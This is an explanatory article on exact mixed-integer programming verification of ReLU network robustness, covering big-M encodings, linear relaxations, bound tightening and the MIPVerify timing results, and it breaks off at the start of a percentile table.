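# Mixed-integer programming verifiers for ReLU networks: how regularisation and time limits affect verification time and certified fraction

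## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network exactly?

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tested. Researchers most often check robustness, which means that a small change to an input should not change the network's answer. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. Image classifiers in particular are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs they misclassify after a change so small that a person may not notice it. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, reproduces a dashboard-camera photograph in which turning one pixel green changes a classifier's answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

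Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that no such change exists for a given input or produces one. This can take a very long time, so people set a time limit per input and accept that some inputs stay undecided. A published result therefore depends on how robust the network is, how hard it is to verify, and how long the verifier had. Training can greatly change how hard a network is to verify.

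### The network and the robustness condition

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get a number z, called the pre-activation. It then outputs max(z, 0), which equals z when z is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). The last layer normally leaves out the max step. In a classifier, its outputs are scores, one per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

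Many classifiers turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, whose exponentials do not fit into a linear program. A verifier can usually ignore softmax and use the raw scores instead. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) showed in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* that one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its raw score is higher by at least ln α. When α = 1, the verifier only needs to check which score is higher.

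Now fix one input x, say a greyscale image whose pixels are numbers between 0 and 1. The perturbation set contains every changed version x′ that counts as a small change. In most of the literature that means two things: no coordinate moves by more than ε, and x′ is still a valid input. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of 0.95 can go down to 0.85 but only up to 1. The condition to prove concerns the margin:

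margin(x′) = score of the correct class at x′ − highest score of any other class at x′

The network is robust at x if the margin is positive for every x′ in the perturbation set. Since x belongs to its own perturbation set, the network is not robust at any input it misclassifies. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) states the same condition as a search for a point in the set where some other class wins. The network is robust at x if that search has no solution.

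For example, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) computed the range of every score for an image of a handwritten 5 over a set of perturbations to a block of 5 by 10 pixels in its top left corner. The score for "5" never fell below 9.62 and no other score rose above 5.71, so the margin was at least 3.91 for every perturbation in the set.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

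Attacking the network takes little computation and can reveal a violation. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's error and moves back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. If it reaches a misclassified point, that point proves a violation, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. If it does not, there may still be a violation among the infinitely many points in the set that the attack never visited. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) quotes Edsger Dijkstra on the same limitation in software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

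An exact answer lets us measure how much an attack misses. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD put the error under attack at 4.11% of test images, close to the exact value of 4.38%. For a network of the same architecture trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD gave 39.22% and the exact value was 48.98%, so PGD missed an existing adversarial example for nearly one image in ten. Misses were far more likely when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the perturbation set. Past failures also give reason to distrust robustness results based on attacks, since several defences that had withstood the attacks of their day later failed against attacks that researchers built specifically for them.

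### From on/off patterns to a search

Exact verification is possible because a ReLU unit bends in only one place. A small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use as a running example shows what follows from this. It has two inputs and four hidden units in two layers:

z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

z₃ = max(z₁ + 3z₂, 0) and z₄ = max(−z₁ + 2z₂, 0)

The two scores are y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄. If the first class is correct, the margin is y₁ − y₂ = 3z₃ + z₄. For the input (0.5, 0) with ε = 0.1, all four units are on everywhere in the perturbation set, so each max(z, 0) equals z, and substituting through the layers gives a margin of 13x₁ − 9x₂. A linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner, here x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1. The network is robust at this input because the margin there is 4.3, which is positive.

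With ε = 0.2, the first three units are still on for every allowed input, but the fourth is on only where x₁ > 3x₂. The margin is 13x₁ − 9x₂ where the fourth unit is on, with a lowest value of 3.0, and 12x₁ − 6x₂ where it is off, with a lowest value of 2.4. Both values are positive, so the network is robust again, but the proof needs two cases.

In a network of any size, fixing every unit as on or off leaves one linear function, valid on the part of the input space where the units are in those states. Dutta and colleagues prove that each such part is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, so finding the lowest margin on it is easy. But if n units can be either on or off within the perturbation set, there may be 2ⁿ patterns of states, and verification is a search for one whose region contains a point with no positive margin. Many patterns never occur, and in the small network only five of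 the sixteen that four units would allow cover any area of the plane. Verification is still NP-complete, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that naively enumerating cases hits the exponential worst case in practice as well as in theory.

### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, given linear constraints on its variables. Solvers handle even large ones efficiently. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers, and with this requirement efficiency is no longer guaranteed. In verification, these variables are almost always 0 or 1, recording whether a unit is off or on.

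The usual remedy starts with a relaxation, an easier problem in which each 0/1 variable may take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the task is to maximise 5x + 3y subject to 3x + 3y ≤ 4, with x and y each 0 or 1. The relaxation's optimum is 6, at x = 1, y = ⅓. This solution is not permitted, but it shows that no permitted solution can exceed 6. The next step is to split on y. With y = 0, the best choice is x = 1, a permitted solution with value 5. With y = 1, the relaxation reaches only about 4.67, which is worse than 5, so that case can be discarded.

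This is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, called nodes, and discards every node that its relaxation settles. In verification, the quantity of interest is the lowest margin. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes two ways the search can end. It ends with a counterexample if it finds an actual point with a negative margin, and it ends with a proof that the property holds if the relaxations show a positive margin on every remaining node. A node that yields neither a counterexample nor a positive bound must be split again, for instance into a case where some unit is on and a case where it is off.

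*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* recast the leading methods of 2017 as special cases of branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, then built a family of branch-and-bound algorithms from the mixed-integer formulation. Their strategy of splitting on units worked on convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier methods often failed.

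### Exact and incomplete verifiers

An exact verifier, which much of the literature calls complete, decides every input if it has unlimited time. An incomplete verifier avoids most or all of the case-splitting by using a set that contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set, and possibly others. A positive margin across this set proves that the network is robust on that input. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the outputs without a positive margin may be ones the network cannot produce.

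The small network shows how this happens. At ε = 0.1, a crude method that bounds each unit separately finds that z₁ and z₂ are each at least 0.3, so z₃ is at least 1.2, z₄ is at least 0, and the margin is at least 3.6. The true minimum is 4.3. The crude bound is too low because z₁ is smallest when x₂ = −0.1 and z₂ is smallest when x₂ = 0.1, and x₂ cannot take both values at once. If the first score were 4 lower for every input, the true minimum margin would be 0.3, so the network would still be robust, but the crude bound would be −0.4 and the method could not certify the input.

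On real networks the loss can be large. Tjeng and colleagues compared incomplete verifiers with exact distances to the nearest adversarial example on small MNIST networks. When they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, the best incomplete guarantee was less than half of the true distance. But an exact verifier with a time limit can fail to certify inputs that an incomplete one certifies. On another of their networks, an earlier incomplete method certified 372 test images on which the exact verifier ran out of time. With a time limit, an exact verifier also resolves only some of its inputs, although its users can get more answers by waiting longer.

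### Three outcomes and two fractions

For each input, a time-limited run ends with a proof of robustness, a counterexample, or a timeout. Katz and colleagues label these UNSAT, SAT and TIMEOUT. The solver searches for a violation, so UNSAT (unsatisfiable) is the good result and means that no violation exists.

True adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout their perturbation sets. It depends on the network, the data and the choice of perturbation set, but not on the verifier. The certified fraction is the share of test inputs that a particular verifier proves robust within its time limit. It cannot exceed the true adversarial accuracy, but it can be much lower.

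One of the MNIST classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified at ε = 0.1 was trained adversarially, meaning on perturbed inputs chosen to raise the network's error. With a limit of 1,200 seconds, the verifier proved 92.79% of test images robust, found errors for 4.21%, and timed out on the other 3%. The true adversarial accuracy therefore lies between 92.79% and 95.79%.

### The first exact verifiers

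Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, typically with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, could handle networks an order of magnitude larger. It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines logical case-splitting with arithmetic, and it extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex treats the input and output of a unit as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one by one, and splits a unit into on and off cases only after several repairs to that unit.

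The test case was 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold (lower scores are better) whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits.

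Katz and colleagues also tried Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, on eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit. It solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight. This may have reflected a weakness of mixed-integer programming or only of the encoding they used. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) argued that the encoding was at fault and reported easily handling more than 500 ReLU constraints, though on different networks. They used Gurobi to check whether a network can ever produce a given set of outputs. In under a second, it found a state in which a pole-balancing controller pushed its cart the wrong way.

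Others were doing similar work. Cheng and colleagues computed the largest total perturbation that a classifier tolerates. They also checked single images with a one-hour limit, and two queries on a network with 200 hidden units stayed undecided under every encoding they tried. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) gave another formulation.

Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and colleagues, alternates a quick local search with a mixed-integer program that checks whether a better solution exists elsewhere. Its tests gave an early sign that a network's weights matter as much as its size. On random networks of 250 units with a 20-minute limit, Sherlock solved 99 cases out of 100 when 5% of the weights were non-zero, and none when half of them were. These networks were untrained, so the result is only suggestive for trained ones.

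The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2017 and published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019, scaled the mixed-integer approach to networks with over 100,000 units. It found the nearest adversarial example two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, although the Reluplex times came from another group's paper. It also produced the first exact adversarial accuracy for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. For 4.38% of test images, the classifier was wrong or the verifier found a counterexample, and the verifier proved the rest robust. Verification took an average of 3.52 seconds per image for that classifier and 135.74 seconds for the adversarially trained classifier with the 3% of timeouts, which has the same architecture and the same 4,804 units.

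## How does the verifier turn a network into a mixed-integer program?

Tjeng and colleagues released their verifier as MIPVerify, a package for the Julia programming language. For each input, it writes a mixed-integer program and passes it to a solver such as Gurobi. In the build stage, the verifier computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's pre-activation and writes the constraints. In the solve stage, the solver searches for a violation by branch and bound. Better bounds take longer to compute but leave less to search, which can shorten the solve stage.

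Much of the program is easy to write because much of a network is linear. Two inequalities keep each pixel value within ε of its original, and two more keep it between 0 and 1. Each pre-activation is given by a linear equation. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are also linear, as are batch normalisation and dropout once training is over. The difficult parts are the max(z, 0) in every unit and the comparison between the scores at the end.

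### Encoding one unit

Let z be a unit's pre-activation and y its output. Suppose the verifier has already shown that z lies between l and u everywhere in the perturbation set. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable. The verifier then adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first gives y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so a can be 0 only when the unit is off. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds because y = 0 and z is never below l.

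With a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second gives y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, so a can be 1 only when the unit is on or when z = 0, where both values of a give the same output. The third becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway. For either value of a, y equals max(z, 0).

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this equivalence, provided the bounds are valid. If the verifier wrongly set u to 0.5 for a unit whose pre-activation z can reach 0.8, the second and third inequalities would together exclude every input that pushes z above 0.5. The solver could then report a proof of robustness even if one of the excluded inputs were a counterexample. Bounds that are valid but too wide can slow the search without making its answer wrong.

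A stable unit needs only a linear equation and no 0/1 variable, so the solver never has to split on it. If u ≤ 0, the unit is off throughout the perturbation set and the verifier writes y = 0. If l ≥ 0, the unit is on throughout the set and the verifier writes y = z. This can make the program much smaller. In one MNIST classifier with 4,804 units, an average of about 121 were unstable per image.

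Optimisation specialists call this a big-M formulation because the bounds serve as a large constant M that makes an inequality irrelevant when it should not apply. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, cites ten works that use it for ReLU networks. The formulation is compact, with one 0/1 variable and a few inequalities per unit, but according to the survey its relaxation can be poor and depends heavily on the constants. Other formulations avoid the constants, for instance by using an indicator constraint, which states directly that if a = 0 then y = 0. However, according to *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019), these tend to produce programs that are very hard to solve.

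### The triangle

At a node where the solver has not yet fixed a, the relaxation allows any value between 0 and 1. The third inequality then allows a larger y as a rises, and the fourth allows a smaller one. The two limits meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), so the highest output the relaxation allows is

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line from (z, y) = (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU function. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used this linear approximation to help SMT and integer-programming solvers.

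At z = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to the height of the triangle there. That height is 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and 5 with bounds of −10 and 10.

The triangle is the tightest linear relaxation that uses only z. But z is usually a weighted sum of several inputs, and the triangle allows the same outputs for every input with the same z. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give an example with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the pre-activation is −0.5 and the true output y is 0, but the triangle allows y = 0.25. Adding the inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂, which holds for every input in the square, rules this value out. Later encodings add inequalities of this kind.

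### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to show how the encoding, the relaxation and the search fit together. It has one input x, and the perturbation set is everything from −1 to 1. The two units are

y₁ = max(x, 0) and y₂ = max(x − 0.2, 0)

The score of the correct class is 0.25 + y₁ and the score of the only other class is y₂, so

margin = 0.25 + y₁ − y₂

Since y₂ never exceeds y₁ and both are zero for negative x, the true minimum margin is 0.25 and the network is robust. The verifier has to prove this from the constraints.

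The first pre-activation lies between −1 and 1 and the second between −1.2 and 0.8, so both units are unstable. The upper sides of their triangles are y₁ ≤ 0.5(x + 1) and y₂ ≤ 0.4(x + 1). To make the margin as low as possible, the relaxation takes the smallest y₁ and the largest y₂ it can for each x, which gives

0.25 + max(x, 0) − 0.4(x + 1)

The lowest value is −0.15, at x = 0. There the relaxation combines y₁ = 0, which is right, with y₂ = 0.4, which the real network cannot produce at that input. Running the network at x = 0 gives a margin of 0.25, so this point is not a counterexample. The relaxation's negative value leaves open whether the real margin can be negative elsewhere, so the solver has to split.

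Suppose the verifier splits on the second unit. If that unit is off, y₂ = 0 and the margin is 0.25 + y₁, which is at least 0.25. If it is on, y₂ = x − 0.2 and the margin is 0.45 + y₁ − x, which is at least 0.45 because y₁ ≥ x. Both relaxations now have a positive minimum, so the proof is complete.

Splitting on the first unit alone does not improve the bound. When that unit is off, y₁ = 0 and x ≤ 0, but the second unit's triangle still allows y₂ = 0.4 at x = 0, so the minimum margin remains −0.15. When the first unit is on, y₁ = x and x ≥ 0, and the margin can again fall to −0.15 at x = 0. The error comes from the second unit's triangle, which the split leaves unchanged.

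Recomputing the bounds would fix this. If x is at most 0, the second pre-activation is at most −0.2, so the second unit is stably off and the margin is at least 0.25. If x is at least 0, the second pre-activation lies between −0.2 and 0.8, the upper side of its triangle becomes y₂ ≤ 0.8x, and the margin is at least 0.25 + 0.2x. The margin is positive in both cases, so neither needs further branching. MIPVerify computes its bounds before the search starts, so any further tightening inside a node has to come from the solver.

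The bounds −10 and 10 are also valid for the second unit in the original problem, but using them raises the upper side of the triangle to y₂ ≤ 0.5x + 4.9 and lowers the relaxed minimum from −0.15 to −4.65. Splitting on the second unit still gives 0.25 and 0.45, so the wide bounds cause no extra splits here. They would if the constant in the margin were 1 instead of 0.25. The relaxed minimum would then be 0.6 with the original bounds, and the solver could finish without splitting. With the wide bounds it would be −3.9, and the solver would have to split. In a network with hundreds of unstable units, one avoidable split can lead to many more.

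### Interval arithmetic and linear programs

The cheapest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which takes the bounds on one layer's outputs and computes bounds on the next layer's pre-activations. For z = b + w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, with each yⱼ between lⱼ and uⱼ, the formulas are

lower bound of z = b + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over negative weights)

upper bound of z = b + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over negative weights)

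A unit's output bounds are then max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), which go into the formulas for the next layer. The whole computation is a series of matrix operations and takes very little time.

In the first layer these bounds are exact, because each pixel can move independently. In later layers they can be too wide, as they were for the four-unit network earlier. In the two-unit network, y₁ is at least 0 and y₂ is at most 0.8, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.25 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.55. These errors build up in a deep network, because wide bounds on one layer widen the bounds on the next.

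Linear programming gives tighter bounds. To bound a pre-activation, the verifier minimises and then maximises it subject to the constraints of all earlier layers, with every 0/1 variable relaxed. For the margin of the two-unit network, this gives the relaxed minimum of −0.15. Without this relaxation, the bound is the true minimum of 0.25, but each bound then requires its own mixed-integer program.

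Linear-programming bounds take a lot of computation because there are so many of them. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) counts two linear programs per unit, which would be up to 9,608 per image for a network of 4,804 units. The programs also get larger with depth, since each one includes all the earlier layers.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which passes linear bounds from layer to layer without a solver, and compared it with solving linear programs at every layer. Both methods certify a distance within which no adversarial example exists. On a three-layer MNIST network with 20 units per hidden layer, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, Fast-Lin certified an average distance of 0.0229 in about 6 milliseconds. The linear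 programs certified 0.0246, which is 7% more, but took about 7 seconds, over a thousand times as long. Both distances are far below the exact average of 0.0682.

Solving a linear program for every bound is therefore not worth the time. Solving a full mixed-integer program for each bound is usually worse. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) concludes that the effort quickly outweighs what it saves in the later search. Tjeng and colleagues note that the worst-case time is exponential in the number of 0/1 variables, but they also correct an earlier claim by Cheng and colleagues that such a computation is useless unless it finishes. A solver maximising z always has a proven upper bound on the maximum, so the verifier can stop it at any time and use that bound as u.

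MIPVerify works this way. If a bounding step runs out of time, the package compares the best bound so far with the interval bound and keeps the better one (MIPVerify documentation, *Core Operations*). It can compute bounds with interval arithmetic, linear programs or mixed-integer programs. The default is mixed-integer programs (*Single Image* in the same documentation), although the experiments in the original paper stopped at linear programs. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) look for a compromise in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, tightening bounds on smaller pieces of the network, several in parallel.

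### Tightening only where it helps

Tjeng and colleagues avoid most of the linear programs by tightening a unit's bounds only when this could change its encoding. Once the verifier has shown that u ≤ 0, it writes y = 0, whether u is −0.1 or −50. Once it has shown that l ≥ 0, it writes y = z. Tighter bounds can therefore help only units that still look unstable, with l < 0 < u.

Their scheme, progressive bounds tightening, therefore starts with interval arithmetic. It computes the upper bound and stops if this is zero or less. Otherwise it computes the lower bound and stops if this is zero or more. If the unit is still unstable, it repeats the two steps with linear programs. It uses only interval arithmetic in the first layer, where this is already exact. A linear program can also stop as soon as it has proved the relevant sign.

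To see the scheme at work, add a third unit to the small network, with pre-activation c + y₁ − y₂ for some constant c:

| c | Interval lower bound | Linear-programming lower bound | True minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | not needed | 1 | stable, always on |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | stable, always on |
| 0.25 | −0.55 | −0.15 | 0.25 | unstable |

With c = 0.25, the third unit is on for every permitted x, but neither method can prove this, so the verifier gives the unit a 0/1 variable. Whether the verifier treats a unit as stable depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the network.

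### Comparing the scores

The last constraint describes a violation, in which some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. An MNIST classifier has nine wrong classes, so the program needs the maximum of nine scores. Call the scores s₁ to s₉ and their maximum m. The verifier adds one 0/1 variable aᵢ for each, requires these variables to add up to 1, and writes for every class

m ≥ sᵢ and m ≤ sᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ)

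Here lᵢ is the lower bound of sᵢ, and Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other wrong classes. Exactly one aᵢ equals 1, and for that class the two inequalities give m = sᵢ. For the other wrong classes, the second inequality has no effect because its right-hand side is at least Uᵢ. The same constraints also encode max-pooling layers.

The verifier first discards every class that cannot have the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose three wrong classes have scores between 2 and 5, between 1 and 4, and between −3 and 1.5. The third never scores above 1.5 and the first never scores below 2, so the verifier drops the third, along with its 0/1 variable, and does no more work on its bounds. It can also drop any class whose upper bound is below the lower bound of the correct class. If this removes all the wrong classes, the input is robust and no search is needed.

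The number of labels the verifier can eliminate varies greatly between networks. At ε = 0.1, it eliminated an average of 6.57 labels per image for one robustly trained MNIST classifier and 3.14 for an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. It could not eliminate any for a third classifier, which has a single hidden layer. Verification time rose in the same order, reaching an average of 312.43 seconds per image for the third. The slower networks did not all have more unstable units than the faster ones, but the figures cannot separate the effect of eliminating labels from other differences between the networks.

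Besides checking robustness, the solver can use the same constraints to look for the input at which a wrong class wins by the most. To find the nearest adversarial example, the verifier adds a variable d that is at least as large as the change to each pixel, and the solver minimises d. This measures distance by the largest change to any pixel and needs no further 0/1 variables.

### What each part saves

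Tjeng and colleagues tested their design by removing one part at a time (ablation). They used the MNIST classifier with 4,804 units, whose exact error under attack at ε = 0.1 was 4.38%, and limited the solve time to 1,200 seconds per image. The first variant used linear programs without first trying interval arithmetic. The second computed bounds that hold for every valid image and imposed the limit of ε only afterwards. The third replaced each pair of bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as three earlier verifiers had done.

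| Part removed | Total time (s) | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Timeouts | Median nodes | Mean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3.52 | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0% | 0 | 1.91 |
| Progressive tightening | 7.77 | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0% | 0 | 1.91 |
| Restricted input domain | 57.96 | 1.49 | 56.47 | 0.47% | 65 | 649.63 |
| Asymmetric bounds | 4,598.15 | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 3% | 105 | 1,279.06 |

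Times are means per image.

Progressive tightening cut the build time by more than half and left the mean number of nodes unchanged, as expected if the linear programs it skips could not have improved the encoding.

Restricting the input domain matters far more to the search. Without the restriction, the verifier could reuse bounds that hold for every possible image, and the build time fell to 1.49 seconds. (This excludes the 3,593 seconds spent computing those bounds once, or about 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 MNIST test images.) But these bounds are much wider, and the solve time rose about 700-fold. Most units can be on for some image and off for another, so the verifier can prove so many of them stable only near one particular image.

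The result for asymmetric bounds is harder to interpret. In the two-unit network, giving the second unit bounds of −1.2 and 1.2 lowers the relaxed minimum only from −0.15 to −0.25. Stable units may explain part of the larger effect here. A unit with bounds of 0.5 and 3 is always on, but with bounds of −3 and 3 it looks unstable. If the replacement applies to such units, they all need 0/1 variables again. About 97% of the total time was build time, so the 4,598 seconds mainly reflects how symmetric bounds affect this verifier's method of computing bounds.

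None of the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues used the ablation to estimate their speed. They expected their own verifier to be several orders of magnitude faster than the three that used symmetric bounds, and at least one order of magnitude faster than Fischetti and Jo's, which used asymmetric bounds but did not restrict the input domain. These estimates are reasonable, but the ablation is limited evidence for them because the earlier verifiers also computed their bounds in different ways and nobody ran them on this classifier.

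The classifier was also easy to verify. Its training had minimised a bound on the worst-case error, which favours tight bounds, and the solver needed no branching for over 95% of images. The build took nearly all of the 3.52 seconds. On a network where the search takes most of the time, halving the build time would save a much smaller share of the total.

### The comparison with Reluplex

The reported speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude over Reluplex was measured on a different task, finding the nearest adversarial example that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier to completion on small MNIST networks and took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues. On a two-layer network with 20 units per hidden layer, Reluplex averaged between 38 and 360 seconds per image, depending on how the wrong class was chosen. With one more layer of 20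 units, it averaged between 4.7 and 12.6 hours.

Weng and colleagues used a single thread on a 2.0 GHz processor, while Tjeng and colleagues had eight virtual processors at 2.2 GHz. If Tjeng and colleagues' solver made perfect use of all eight, the hardware difference would explain a factor of roughly nine, leaving a speed-up of about ten to a hundred times. The choice of solver also affects the time, and Gurobi has had many years of general-purpose development.

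The comparison covers only very small networks, because Weng and colleagues found Reluplex feasible on MNIST only for networks with fewer than 100 units. It was also a hard test for Reluplex, because MNIST networks take 784 inputs and Reluplex's original aircraft networks took five. Neither verifier is now state of the art. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the leading tools now combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound instead of relying on a compact mixed-integer program alone.

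## Why does solving time rise so steeply with unstable units?

Among the ReLU units, only the unstable ones bring 0/1 variables into the program, and the solver may have to try both values of each. Let U be the number of unstable units for one image. The first gives two cases, the second splits each of those in two, and so on, so U units allow at most

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵁ

on/off patterns. Fixing a pattern leaves a linear program, which takes time polynomial in its size. In the worst case the solver must work through all 2ᵁ of them. Making one unit stable halves that number, and making ten stable divides it by 1,024.

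Stable units do not appear in this bound. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) offer the intuition in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network with 1,000 units, of which 100 require branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 units that all require it. The variables that compare the scores add little to the bound. Exactly one of them equals 1, so nine remaining wrong classes multiply the number of cases by nine, about as much as three more unstable units would.

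### Why the search is usually far smaller

In the MNIST classifier used in the ablation, about 121 units are unstable for an average image, which allows about 10³⁶ on/off patterns. Solving one linear program per pattern, at a million per second, would take about 10²³ years. Yet Gurobi explored fewer than two nodes per image on average, and usually none.

The search reaches the bound of 2ᵁ linear programs only if no relaxation settles a node early. If a relaxation settles a node after k splits, it can take the place of up to 2ᵁ⁻ᵏ linear programs, and if the first relaxation settles the problem, no branching is needed. Fixing one unit can also force others on or off, as it did in the two-unit network. Katz and colleagues saw similar savings with Reluplex, which could ignore or discard many units, cutting the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

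The time can still rise this fast because each further drop in the starting bound, the relaxed minimum at the start of the search, multiplies the size of the search tree. This bound equals the true minimum margin minus the error of the relaxation. Suppose every split raises the relaxed minimum by 0.1 in both new cases. If it starts at −0.15, two rounds of splitting make it positive, and the tree ends in 4 cases. Starting from −0.95 takes ten rounds and 1,024 cases, and starting from −1.95 takes twenty rounds and about a million. Real splits raise the minimum by unequal amounts, but the tree grows in the same way.

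The relaxation replaces each unstable unit's exact ReLU function with a triangle, which can lower the starting bound. If the resulting error is spread over many units, splitting on any one of them removes only a small part of it.

### Eleven verification runs

Tjeng and colleagues recorded the number of unstable units, the nodes explored and the solving time for eleven combinations of network and ε. Two use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, and the other nine use MNIST. In the table, "LP" and "SDP" mark networks trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case error, computed from a linear or a semidefinite relaxation respectively. "PGD" marks adversarially trained networks. The rows are ordered by number of unstable units, and all figures after the number of units are means per image.

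| Network | Training | ε | Units | Unstable units | Labels eliminated | Nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | PGD | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 87 | 3.69 |
| Small convolutional | LP | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 | 5.84 | 16 | 7.32 |
| Small convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 1.9 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional | LP | 0.3 | 4,804 | 151 | 4.57 | 32 | 5.13 |
| Small convolutional | LP | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 2.67 | 57 | 5.07 |
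| One hidden layer | SDP | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 4,641 | 312.43 |
| Large convolutional | LP | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 8.2 | 46.33 |
| Small convolutional (CIFAR-10) | LP | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 7.06 | 196 | 22.41 |
| Small convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 750 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional | LP | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 5.43 | 306 | 98.79 |
| Residual (CIFAR-10) | LP | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 41 | 15.23 |

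The two small convolutional MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 give the clearest comparison. They have the same architecture, but the one trained on an LP bound has 121 unstable units and the other has 546. Tjeng and colleagues describe the second network's verification time as two orders of magnitude longer, although the factor calculated from their figures is about 39. The mean number of search nodes rose by a factor of about 390. Total time rose less because nearly all of the faster network's time went to the build stage. Without the time limit, the slower network's averages would be higher.

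From such comparisons, Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solving time depends less on the total number of units than on how many are unstable and how many labels remain. The table supports the claim about unstable units. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across the eleven runs, mean time has a rank correlation of 0.67 with the number of unstable units, but only 0.25 with the total number of units.

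The correlation between unstable units and mean nodes is only 0.41. The number of unstable units may predict total time better than it predicts the number of nodes because unstable units also lengthen the build stage, in which the verifier computes linear-programming bounds for them. Eleven runs are too few for precise estimates, and the networks differ in many ways besides their number of unstable units.

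### A few images take most of the work

The nodes are also unevenly distributed across images, which the averages don't show. The next table gives percentiles of the number of nodes per image for the five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1.

| Network | Median | 90th | 95th | 99th | 99.9th | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
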